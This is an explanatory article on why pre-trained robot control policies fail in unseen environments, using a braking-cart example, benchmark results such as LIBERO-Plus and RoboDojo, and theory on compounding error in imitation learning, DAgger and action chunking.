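# Pre-trained decision models in unseen environments: why learned control policies fail, how they adapt, and the limits of generalisation

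## What a trained policy is and how its environment can change

A pre-trained decision model is a computer program, today usually a neural network, that picks actions using what it learned from stored experience. These models control robot arms, humanoids and mobile robots. Engineers prefer to train them in advance because trial and error on real equipment is expensive and sometimes dangerous. But stored experience comes from particular rooms, machines and tasks, and the place of use seldom matches them exactly. A model that did well in training may then choose badly, even if its hardware and code have no faults. Researchers in reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards), imitation learning and control engineering all study this failure and share most of their vocabulary.

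### A cart, a wall and a wet floor

Consider a cart that rolls towards a wall at 2 m/s. It must stop before it touches the wall, and the nearer it stops the better, because someone has to unload it there. Once the brake goes on it stays on, and friction with the floor slows the cart. The stopping distance is

v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². A dry floor with μ = 0.4 gives 0.51 m. A wet floor with μ = 0.2 gives 1.02 m.

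The *state* consists of the facts that, together with the next action, determine what happens next: here the distance to the wall and the speed, for a given floor. The *observation* is whatever the sensors deliver, say a range reading and a wheel-speed reading. Neither reports friction. The *action*, which the cart's computer chooses ten times a second, is to brake or to roll on. After each action comes a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Let it be 0 until the run ends, then 1 minus the remaining distance in metres if the cart has stopped short of the wall, and 0 if it has hit it. The *return* is the total reward over a run, or episode, often with later rewards discounted:

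r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with γ between 0 and 1. The cart example uses γ = 1, so the return is just the final score.

A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Control engineers call it a feedback controller and usually minimise a cost, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a reward. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) treat the two formulations as equivalent. Suppose training on dry floors has produced a policy that brakes the cart 0.6 m from the wall. The cart stops with 0.09 m to spare and receives a reward of 0.91. On a wet floor, the policy still brakes at 0.6 m, so the cart hits the wall at √(2² − 2 × 0.2 × 9.81 × 0.6), or about 1.3 m/s, and receives a reward of 0.

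A *value function* estimates the return still to come. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a standard tutorial, defines two versions. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. When the cart is 1.2 m from the wall on the dry floor, rolling on has a value of 0.91 and braking at once has a value of only 0.31, since the cart would stop well short of the wall. On the wet floor, braking has a value of 0.82 and rolling on has a value of 0. The ranking of the two actions reverses even though the sensor readings are identical.

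### Families of environments

The usual formal model of this setting is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a tuple (S, A, T, R, p, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function, p the distribution of starting states, and γ the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the policy's observations leave out part of the state, the process is *partially observable*.

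One MDP describes one floor, so describing unseen floors takes a family of MDPs. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a *contextual MDP*, which is a family of MDPs with the same actions, indexed by a context c. The context determines the transition function, the rewards, the starting states and how states turn into observations. For the cart, c could be μ. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, c is the random seed that determines the level. The standard Procgen test is to train a policy on 200 levels and score it over the full range of levels.

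Kirk and colleagues hold the context constant within an episode, which is convenient but not always true. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) describes a robot that leaves a paved path to let a pedestrian pass and moves onto grass, where friction is quite different. He also separates contexts that the environment imposes, such as gravity or terrain, from those that the agent's own behaviour drives, such as battery charge or motor wear. A wet floor is an imposed context, while worn brakes are agent-driven because they get worse the more the cart brakes.

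How well a policy performs can depend heavily on whether it receives c as an input. Biedenkapp's toy example has one state, an action that is 0 or 1 and a context that is 0 or 1, with a reward of 1 only when action and context differ. Without c, the policy can't tell which action is right. The effect is milder for the cart. If half the floors are dry and half wet, the best single braking point is 1.2 m, which gives an average return of 0.56. A policy that receives μ can brake at 0.6 m on dry floors and 1.2 m on wet ones, and averages 0.86. So a policy that copes on every floor may still earn much less than one that chooses its braking point for each floor.

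The *generalisation gap* puts a number on the loss in new environments. Write R(π, C) for the expected return of policy π averaged over a set of contexts C. Then

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

The dry-trained cart has a gap of 0.91 − 0 = 0.91 when tested on wet floors. However, a low gap does not necessarily mean a good policy. A cart that never brakes scores 0 on both floors, so its gap is 0. A cart that always brakes at 1.2 m has a gap of 0.31 − 0.82 = −0.51, because this scoring favours early braking on a slippery floor. Kirk and colleagues discuss both problems, noting that a random policy also has a gap near 0 and that rewards may not be comparable across the training and test environments. They recommend using the return in the test environments as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

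A gap also means little without a description of the two sets. A policy trained on floors with μ between 0.3 and 0.5 interpolates at 0.35 and extrapolates at 0.2. An intermediate case arises when more than one factor varies. Suppose the training runs cover every floor at 1 m/s, but speeds up to 3 m/s only on the dry floor. The policy is then tested at 1.5 m/s on a damp floor with μ = 0.35. Training included that speed and that friction, but never together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. All of these tests are *zero-shot* if the policy goes into the new environment with no data from it and no change to the model, so anyone claiming zero-shot success should always state what was new.

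### Two kinds of offline training, and the models that come out

*Offline training* means training on a fixed store of recorded experience, with no new interaction. The simpler kind is *behaviour cloning*, which needs an expert but no rewards. The data are pairs of an observation o and the expert's action a, and training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the sum of log π(a | o) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning. The expert need not be human. Schoellig and colleagues describe networks that learn to reproduce the commands of a slow optimising controller and then run much faster than it does. Recordings of a driver who brakes at 0.6 m on a dry floor would produce a network that does the same. The recordings would contain nothing about a cart that is already in trouble, which is one reason small errors can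 build up.

*Offline reinforcement learning* starts from records of state, action, reward and next state, which may come from good drivers and bad ones, and looks for the policy that would earn the highest return in actual use. Many of its algorithms learn Q by making it agree with itself from one step to the next:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and an average replaces the right-hand side if outcomes are random. If some recorded drivers braked at 1.2 m and a few at 0.6 m, the rewards identify 0.6 m as the better choice on a dry floor, whereas cloning the whole collection would reproduce the mixture. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions: what would have happened under a course of action different from the recorded one? Everything then depends on *coverage*, that is, on how well the data include the states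 and actions that a good policy would need. No algorithm can go and collect what is missing, so most methods apply *pessimism* and deliberately lower the estimated value of actions that the data do not cover.

Many of the largest policies now in use on robots are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which are networks trained first on web images and text and then further trained to output robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a VLA as π(Aₜ | oₜ), where the observation oₜ contains camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own joint readings, and Aₜ is a short sequence of future actions. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *RT-2*. They divided each continuous component of a robot arm's movement into 256 steps and had the network output the step numbers as if they were words. Their model generalised to new targets,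 and could place objects on icons or numbers that never appeared as targets in the robot data, but its physical skills stayed within the range of the recorded ones.

Kadam and Parsa report that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters. One model, π₀, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Schoellig and colleagues say VLAs learn mainly by imitation, often with some reinforcement learning. Most VLAs receive input from only the current time step. This is a handicap on a wet floor, because a network without memory cannot compare the braking it commanded a moment ago with the slowing that followed.

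### Five kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters in use. The term covers several kinds of change, each of which can affect the cart.

Observations can change while the cart and the floor stay the same. Suppose a replacement range finder reads 0.2 m too long. The cart brakes when the reading is 0.6 m, but the wall is then only 0.4 m away, so the cart hits it at about 0.9 m/s even on a dry floor. For a robot that works from images, changed lighting or a moved camera is the same kind of change.

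A shift in dynamics changes the consequence of an action, as the wet floor does. The range finder's readings are still correct and the policy takes the action it learned, so improving the range finder would not help.

Starting states shift when, for example, someone releases the cart at 3 m/s. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the cart now needs 1.15 m to stop on the dry floor. A policy that was trained only at 2 m/s and uses only distance to decide when to brake still brakes at 0.6 m, so the cart collides at about 2.1 m/s. The physics is unchanged, but the cart is now in states that did not occur in training.

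The goal or reward can change, for example if the unloading point moves to a line 1 m from the wall. The cart still stops 0.09 m from the wall, as precisely as before, but this is now the wrong place. Its sensor readings cannot reveal the mistake. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy facing varied rewards often needs some indication of the goal, such as a written instruction.

The remaining kind of change comes from the policy itself. A policy's actions determine which states it meets, so a new policy meets different states from the policy that produced the data. In the expert's dry-floor recordings, the cart has always slowed to about 1.6 m/s by the time it is 0.4 m from the wall. If the learned policy brakes one decision too late, the cart is still moving at 2 m/s at that distance, a state that never occurs in the data. Levine and colleagues add that the search for high returns also pushes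 a policy towards actions the data barely cover.

Terms vary between authors. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names four kinds of external shift: observation-mechanism, transition-dynamics, initial-state and reward-mechanism. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where weather and light alter the observations, the road surface alters the dynamics, the location alters the starting states and the destination alters the reward. In practice these shifts also occur together. Rain, for example, would change at least the car's view and its grip on the road.

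Researchers have not given these kinds of change equal attention. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the states, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone. They explain that it is easier to rearrange or repaint a simulated scene than to build a simulator with adjustable physics. A good score on a benchmark that varies only states or observations may therefore be weak evidence that a policy can handle changed dynamics, such as a wet floor.

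### What can change after deployment

*Adaptation* is any change in behaviour that comes from experience in the new environment, whether or not the model's weights change. A policy that fails on its first run there may still do better on its tenth. Some adaptation can occur even in zero-shot tests, since Kirk and colleagues allow a policy with memory to adjust within its single test episode.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that offline training should prepare a policy for such adaptation. It distinguishes four forms of adaptation by the data each needs and by what happens to the policy's weights. The forms can be combined. Adaptation does not always require rewards. A policy with memory can learn from observations alone if they show how the environment behaves, and brief retraining often relies on an existing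 value function when no new rewards are available. The table lists the paper's four forms and adds the cart example.

| Form of adaptation | Data from the new environment | Do the weights change? | How behaviour changes | The cart on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context adaptation | Limited | No | The network's next action depends on its memory of recent experience | After one long skid, the network brakes earlier on the next run |
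| Planning at test time | Limited | No | A search compares predicted futures, often with a learned model of the dynamics | The computer estimates friction from the skid, simulates several braking points and picks the best |
| Brief retraining at test time | Limited | Yes, temporarily | A few weight updates on recent experience | The network adjusts to this floor, and the original weights return afterwards |
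| Lasting online fine-tuning | Extended | Yes, lastingly | Continued reinforcement learning on experience that the policy gathers itself | Many wet runs produce a permanently revised policy |

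## How much performance is lost in new environments

Simulated robot manipulation is good for measuring the loss because researchers can change one thing about a scene and leave the rest alone. Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out written instructions such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Its four suites have ten tasks each. Three focus on spatial layout, objects and goals respectively, and the fourth, Long, has tasks with several steps. Policies learn from recorded demonstrations of these tasks. Researchers then usually test a policy by running each task 50 times and reporting the percentage of the 2,000 runs that succeed.

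By 2025 many models succeeded in more than 90% of runs. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this proves little, because a typical test task has the same instruction, objects, background and success condition as a training task. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, usually by too little for a person to notice. A policy can therefore score very well by repeating the movements in its training data.

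### Seven changes to familiar tasks

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, kept the tasks and changed the conditions. Their benchmark has 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks, covering seven kinds of change:

- extra objects, or a target object in a new place
- a different position or angle for the external camera
- a different starting pose for the arm
- a reworded instruction
- different lighting
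- different table and background textures
- noise or blur in the images

They ran ten models with publicly released weights. The table gives the success rates of four, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
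| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |

Across all ten models, performance fell by an average of 62 percentage points when the camera changed, 60 when the starting pose changed, and 23 when the background changed. A model that still works with a new tablecloth may therefore fail when someone moves the camera slightly.

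A second camera on the robot's wrist explains some of the differences between models. The camera test moves only the external camera, so the wrist camera still gives the policy the close-up view it had in training. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of these runs with its wrist camera and 16.8% without it. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external view with a black image, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. With both views black, success fell almost to zero. The wrist camera did not help with a new starting pose, and OpenVLA-OFT did slightly better without it.

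OpenVLA-OFT's 81.5% on reworded instructions is weak evidence of good language understanding, because rewording does little harm to a policy whose actions hardly depend on the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, the model did about as well as before on the Object suite, and much worse only on Long. When they named a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero and the arm tended to reach for the original object. They conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely, but that seems too strong for all the models they tested. Rewording lowered π₀'s success by 33 points and OpenVLA's by 50, so the words must have had some influence on what those two did.

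Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour with cruder changes. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for its usual place and closed on empty space. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" left the movement nearly unchanged. When they shifted the target objects, OpenVLA and π₀ always failed beyond 0.2 units on the study's scale, while the newer π₀.₅ still had some success up to about 0.4.

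π₀ and OpenVLA-OFT did much better under changed layouts in LIBERO-Plus, with success rates of 70% to 77%, but that category mixes moved targets with added clutter. Fei and colleagues' breakdown shows that clutter did little harm to several models and that moving the targets did much more. The distance moved also matters, so a success rate for "moved objects" is hard to interpret unless the tester reports how far they moved.

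Policies can also fail when they have to combine familiar skills in a new sequence. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

### Later models

Some models from 2026 lose much less. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA called ABot-M0 on LIBERO, where it achieved 96.75% success. They then tested it without further training on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, where it achieved 80.03%. That is a loss of about 17 points, compared with roughly 27 for OpenVLA-OFT and 41 for π₀. ABot-M0 succeeded in about 94% to 95% of runs with new lighting or backgrounds. As with earlier models, success was lower with a moved camera (65.7%) or a new starting pose (60.8%).

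A high LIBERO score does not guarantee good performance on altered versions of the same tasks. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several policies on a fixed sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus variants. FastWAM, a policy built on a video-generation model, scored 97.0% on LIBERO and 55.3% on the sample. One of their own policies, built on a vision-language model, scored 96.6% and 81.1%. Among policies that do well on LIBERO, then, the score is almost no help in predicting how much performance they will lose when the tasks are altered.

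Adding a second training objective raised the policy's LIBERO-Plus score from 77.0% to 81.1%, with the architecture and training settings held fixed. Besides learning to choose actions, the network learned to predict features of the camera image recorded a moment later. The prediction is needed only in training, so the finished policy runs no differently.

### RoboDojo

*StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 98.8% on LIBERO for a deliberately simple VLA, though the four suite scores it lists average 97.9%, so the figure may be a slip. The same design succeeded in 3.2% of runs on a newer benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, described in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That study tested 30 policies after training them on the benchmark's demonstrations, 100 for each training task.

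As of 3 July 2026, the best of these was Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which averaged 13.07 out of 100, with credit for partly completed tasks, and fully succeeded in 8.8% of runs. Human experts steering the same simulated robot scored 80.42 and succeeded in 76% of runs. They each had over 1,000 hours of practice and had helped record the training data, so their score shows that the tasks are feasible, but not how well a novice would do.

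The tasks are hard even in familiar scenes, so these totals don't isolate the effect of new ones. Twelve of the tasks allow a direct comparison, because half of their test runs use the standard scene and the other half have new backgrounds, lighting and target objects, with up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored 21.98 in the standard scenes and 1.57 in the randomised ones. π₀.₅ went from 20.92 to 5.82. Spatial Forcing, which adds training in 3D spatial structure to π₀.₅, went from 21.25 to 6.98. The three policies had similar scores in the standard scenes and lost between 67% and 93% of them in the randomised ones.

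Chen and colleagues also tested ten policies on physical robots, using 18 tasks across three types of arm. π₀.₅ came first with a score of 22.9 and full success in 12.8% of runs, while human operators succeeded every time. π₀.₅ scored 32.0 on one type of arm and 9.1 on another, but each arm had its own tasks and training data, so the difference doesn't isolate the performance lost on an unfamiliar robot.

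By the end of September, a system called Simate had taken first place on the RoboDojo leaderboard, according to Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026). General-purpose language models have also become strong at robot control. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as central to this change. In November, language models held the top two places in the company's index, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best policy now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of tasks, up from 25% of tasks three months earlier. July's scores therefore probably understate what the best current systems can do. It is unclear whether the relative loss in new scenes has shrunk, since overall scores can also rise through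 better performance in familiar scenes.

### Real networks and real homes

Nearly all of these measurements come from simulators. An older experiment on video streaming, a quite different control problem, shows that simulated comparisons can mislead. A streaming service sends a programme in short chunks and must choose how heavily to compress each one. Lighter compression improves the picture but makes the chunk more likely to arrive late and stall the video. *Learning in situ* (Yan et al., 2020) compared several controllers on Puffer, a free television-streaming website that assigned each viewing session to one of them at random. The experiment streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users, who did not know which controller they had. Sophisticated and machine-learned controllers that had done well in network emulators struggled to beat a simple rule based only on how much video was waiting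 in the viewer's buffer.

An emulator of this kind imitates a network by replaying recorded connection speeds. Real connections vary far more than any modest set of recordings and include rare, very bad stretches. A controller trained in the emulator encounters few of these, although they have a large effect on stalls. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on Puffer's own traffic to predict how long the next chunks would take to arrive, and a conventional planning algorithm used those predictions to choose the compression. The resulting controller, Fugu, outperformed the others. A version of Fugu trained in emulation did worse on the real network, which suggests that the source of the data mattered as well as the design.

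Physical robots have had few trials of this size or rigour. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. It found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer to new objects, places or tasks, and advised readers not to assume transfer unless it is explicitly shown. For example, one robot could open a lockbox and a door with a key, but its makers didn't show it opening any other locks. The survey describes commercial warehouse picking as more than 99% reliable, but warehouse operators can design the surroundings around the robot. Navigation has also reached commercial use, partly because an error of 10 cm seldom matters when a robot crosses a room.

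The clearest exceptions in homes were folding laundry and tidying bedrooms, where the company Physical Intelligence reported success with unfamiliar items in homes outside the training data. The lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that robots can't do a task, and Rivière and Denain published in February, before the autumn's rapid gains. But many of the successes they list are based on companies' own claims and videos. For most of the tasks, nobody had published a figure comparable to those from LIBERO-Plus.

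### What a sound test needs

The test environments must not have been used in training, which is hard to ensure in simulation. NVIDIA notes that researchers often fine-tune a model on images from one simulator and then test it in the same simulator, so the graphics are familiar even when the arrangement of objects is new. Reconstructing real rooms from photographs avoids this problem, but can take more than an hour per scene.

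Developers can also fit their choices to a public test without training on it. For example, Yu and colleagues compared several versions of two of their policies on LIBERO-Plus, then used the best version of each in their comparison with other models, which tends to inflate the result. RoboDojo's organisers partly guard against this by also running each official entry on hidden layouts to check the score from the public ones.

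Reports of a result also need to state what was new to the policy. On RoboTwin, a benchmark with 50 two-armed tasks, ABot-M0 succeeded in 85.9% of runs in clean scenes and 85.1% in randomised ones. Its training data included demonstrations in randomised scenes, so, as Ma and colleagues note, the result doesn't establish generalisation from clean scenes alone. In the RoboDojo comparison, by contrast, the demonstrations of the twelve tasks came only from the standard scene, though a separate set of 100 simple pick-and-place recordings gave the policies some exposure to varied backgrounds and clutter.

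Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid. The model practises each task for five episodes and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. A good score would show that the model can apply what it practised in new scenes, which is a weaker claim than success on a task it has never tried.

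Success rates are also uncertain when they come from few trials. If a robot succeeds in 5 runs out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 24% to 76%, so the policy could be poor or fairly good. With 25 successes in 50 runs, the interval is about 37% to 63%, and it takes roughly 1,000 runs to get within 3 points either way. RoboDojo's physical test has 10 runs per task, which is too few to judge a single task, although the 180 runs per policy give a better estimate of the average. LIBERO-Plus has only one run per variant, which gives a precise overall figure for ABot-M0 but almost no information about any particular variant.

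To measure how much a result depends on luck in training, researchers have to train the policy several times from different random seeds and test each copy. Running the same network more times can't measure this. Chen and colleagues used three seeds for most of their simulated entries, but only one for each physical arm.

Finally, the test needs a baseline trained in the test environment. On a wet floor, the dry-trained cart's score falls from 0.91 to 0, whereas a cart trained there would score 0.82. So only 0.09 of the drop occurs because the best possible score is lower on a wet floor, and the other 0.82 occurs because the cart wasn't trained there. If the cart were released half a metre from the wall, even the wet-trained policy would crash, so a score of 0 would not be evidence of poor generalisation.

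RoboDojo's human operators serve part of this purpose. They averaged 90.05 on the twelve tasks with standard and randomised scenes, so the new scenes are manageable, but a human score doesn't show how well the same network would do with the right training data. Physical Intelligence made the more direct comparison for its tidying robot. After training on data from about 104 homes, π₀.₅ performed nearly as well in unfamiliar homes as a version trained in the test homes. It still often failed on the first try, but unfamiliar rooms can explain only a small part of those failures.

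## How small errors build up in policies that copy experts

A policy that copies an expert can fail even in the room where its training data was collected, with the same lighting, objects and robot. A small mistake, such as braking slightly late, can take it into a state that the expert never reached. There it is more likely to make another mistake and move further from the states in the expert's data. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

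### Why a low training error can mislead

For a policy π that observes the full state, the behaviour-cloning objective is to minimise

E[−log π(a* | s)], with s from d(π*)

where a* is the action of the expert π* in state s, and d(π*) is the distribution of states that the expert visits. In use, the policy's success depends on how it acts in d(π), the states that it visits itself. The two distributions agree at the start of a run and can separate after the first mistake. Testing the policy on recordings kept out of training doesn't reveal the problem, because those recordings also come from d(π*).

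Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. A simple worst case shows why. Suppose that the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path. The first wrong action costs 1, and the policy never recovers, so it pays 1 at every remaining step too. In a task of T steps, the first mistake comes at step t with probability (1 − ε)^(t−1) ε and costs T − t + 1 in total. Adding up over all t gives the expected cost:

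Σ (1 − ε)^(t−1) ε (T − t + 1) ≈ ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

The approximation holds when εT is small. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds at the cart's decision rate, the expected cost is about 5. If each mistake added 1 to the cost and did not affect later steps, the expected cost would be only εT = 0.1. About 90% of runs contain no mistakes and the rest have an average cost of about 50, so a handful of test runs could easily include no mistakes. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected cost to about 19.

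Ross and Bagnell's general bound limits the policy's expected cost to at most εT² more than the expert's, if no single step costs more than 1. The excess cost does grow quadratically in some tasks, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. In many other tasks, mistakes are harmless or easy to correct. Whether the cart can recover from a late decision depends on how much room the expert leaves. If the expert brakes at 0.6 m, a cart that brakes one decision late, at 0.4 m, can no longer stop in time. An expert who braked at 0.8 m would leave room for one late decision.

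### DAgger

More recordings of the expert may not help if they all follow the same path. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., a cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle when right next to it.

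Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which gathers data in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and store the states it visits, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and retrain the policy on the whole collection.
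5. Repeat from step 2 for several rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also make some of the decisions in the early rounds, so that the data don't fill up with states that only a very poor policy would reach. On the kart track, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

The theory behind DAgger uses u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the learner acts for the first few steps of a run and the expert does the rest, letting the learner act for one more step adds at most u, and only if the two disagree at that step. If they disagree at a rate ε *on the learner's own states*, going from full expert control to full learner control over T steps adds at most uTε. With u = 2 and the earlier numbers, that is 0.2. But if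 one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T. DAgger can't teach the cart to recover from late braking at 0.4 m, because no action would save it there.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where J is the expected total cost and O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T. The term ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. It stays large if the network is too simple to copy the expert in all of those states. This version of the guarantee also assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss (one with a single, well-defined minimum), which neural networks generally don't have.

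DAgger is a lot of work for the expert, who must remain available throughout training and judge what to do in situations the learned policy produced. Twenty rounds on the kart track required about 20,000 steering labels. For Mario, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so labels were easy to obtain. DAgger also requires running a flawed policy, which does no harm in a game but would drive a real cart into the wall.

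### Longer tasks without quadratic growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can avoid quadratic growth without any help from the expert during training. They use the logarithmic loss given above. In their proof, they analyse the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert *anywhere* in a run, rather than the error rate per step. The learner and the expert are in the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of ever disagreeing is the same along the expert's path as along the learner's, and whatever happens after the first mistake can't increase it.

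A run that contains a disagreement loses at most R_max, the largest total reward available. Suppose the expert is deterministic, there are n recorded runs, and training chooses from a finite set of |Π| policies that includes the expert's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of reward is at most

8 R_max log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The length of the task doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R_max = T and the loss grows linearly.

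This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result, which holds ε constant as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of recorded runs constant. Longer runs contain more examples, so the error per step can fall. In the worst case above, doubling T to 200 while halving ε to 0.0005 raises the expected cost from about 5 to about 10. If ε stayed the same, the cost would rise to about 20.

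This result assumes that the same network parameters serve every time step, as they do in almost all practical systems, and that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, which is doubtful for a human driver. If each step has its own policy, quadratic growth remains and DAgger can help. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can also grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, interactive methods can't beat cloning with this loss, but they still expect interaction to have practical benefits that the theory doesn't capture. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall in reward did not grow with the length of the task.

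### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' guarantee depends on the learner matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time. This is feasible when the choice is between braking and rolling on, but a steering angle or motor torque will nearly always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that a learner can get within about 1/n of a continuous function from n examples and still almost never match it exactly. How well the learner performs then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow over time.

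Small errors can build up even in a *stable* system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks that are stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, and proved that cloning can still fail badly in them. If the learned policy is smooth, deterministic and without memory, its error when run for T steps on some of these tasks is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130.

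The proof uses two systems that produce identical recordings, because the expert never strays in one particular direction. Call a deviation in that direction x, and let a be the strength of the learner's reaction to it. With one parameter of the construction set to 0.4, a policy that copies the recorded actions multiplies x at every step by

1.4 + a in the first system, and −0.9 + a in the second

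The deviation shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, and no value of a does this for both systems. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes x grow by 15% per step in either system, so a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 within 50 steps. Each expert reacts to deviations in a way that suits its own system, but the recordings contain no deviations, so the reaction never appears in them. The first system is stable when left alone because a second quantity limits the growth of x, but the recorded actions cancel that effect, so a policy that copies them removes the stability.

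The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, because it restricts the kind of policy learned, whatever method produces it. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on one of these tasks, error fell on held-out recordings but rose when the policies controlled the system. Random actions did better than every learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that, for some systems that are unstable without control, error grows like 2^T for any method that has only ordinary recordings of the expert. These are worst cases. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments had continuous actions, but its error did not grow this way.

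### Action chunks and deliberate disturbances

The theorem leaves open two ways to limit the build-up of errors: a more complex kind of policy, or recordings that cover more of the space around the expert's path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a common version of each works.

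In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy uses a new observation. Many VLAs work this way. If the system is stable without feedback from the policy, deviations shrink while a chunk runs, and the policy has fewer chances to amplify them by reacting to them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable in the learner's implicit model of the system, which need not be accurate. The chunks can be fairly short, because the required length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and the policy.

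Robot arms often meet the stability condition when the policy outputs target positions, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each target. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 expert runs, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action helped much less. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made performance far worse. Chunking also delays reactions. With chunks of five decisions, the cart could travel 1 m in half a second without responding to anything new.

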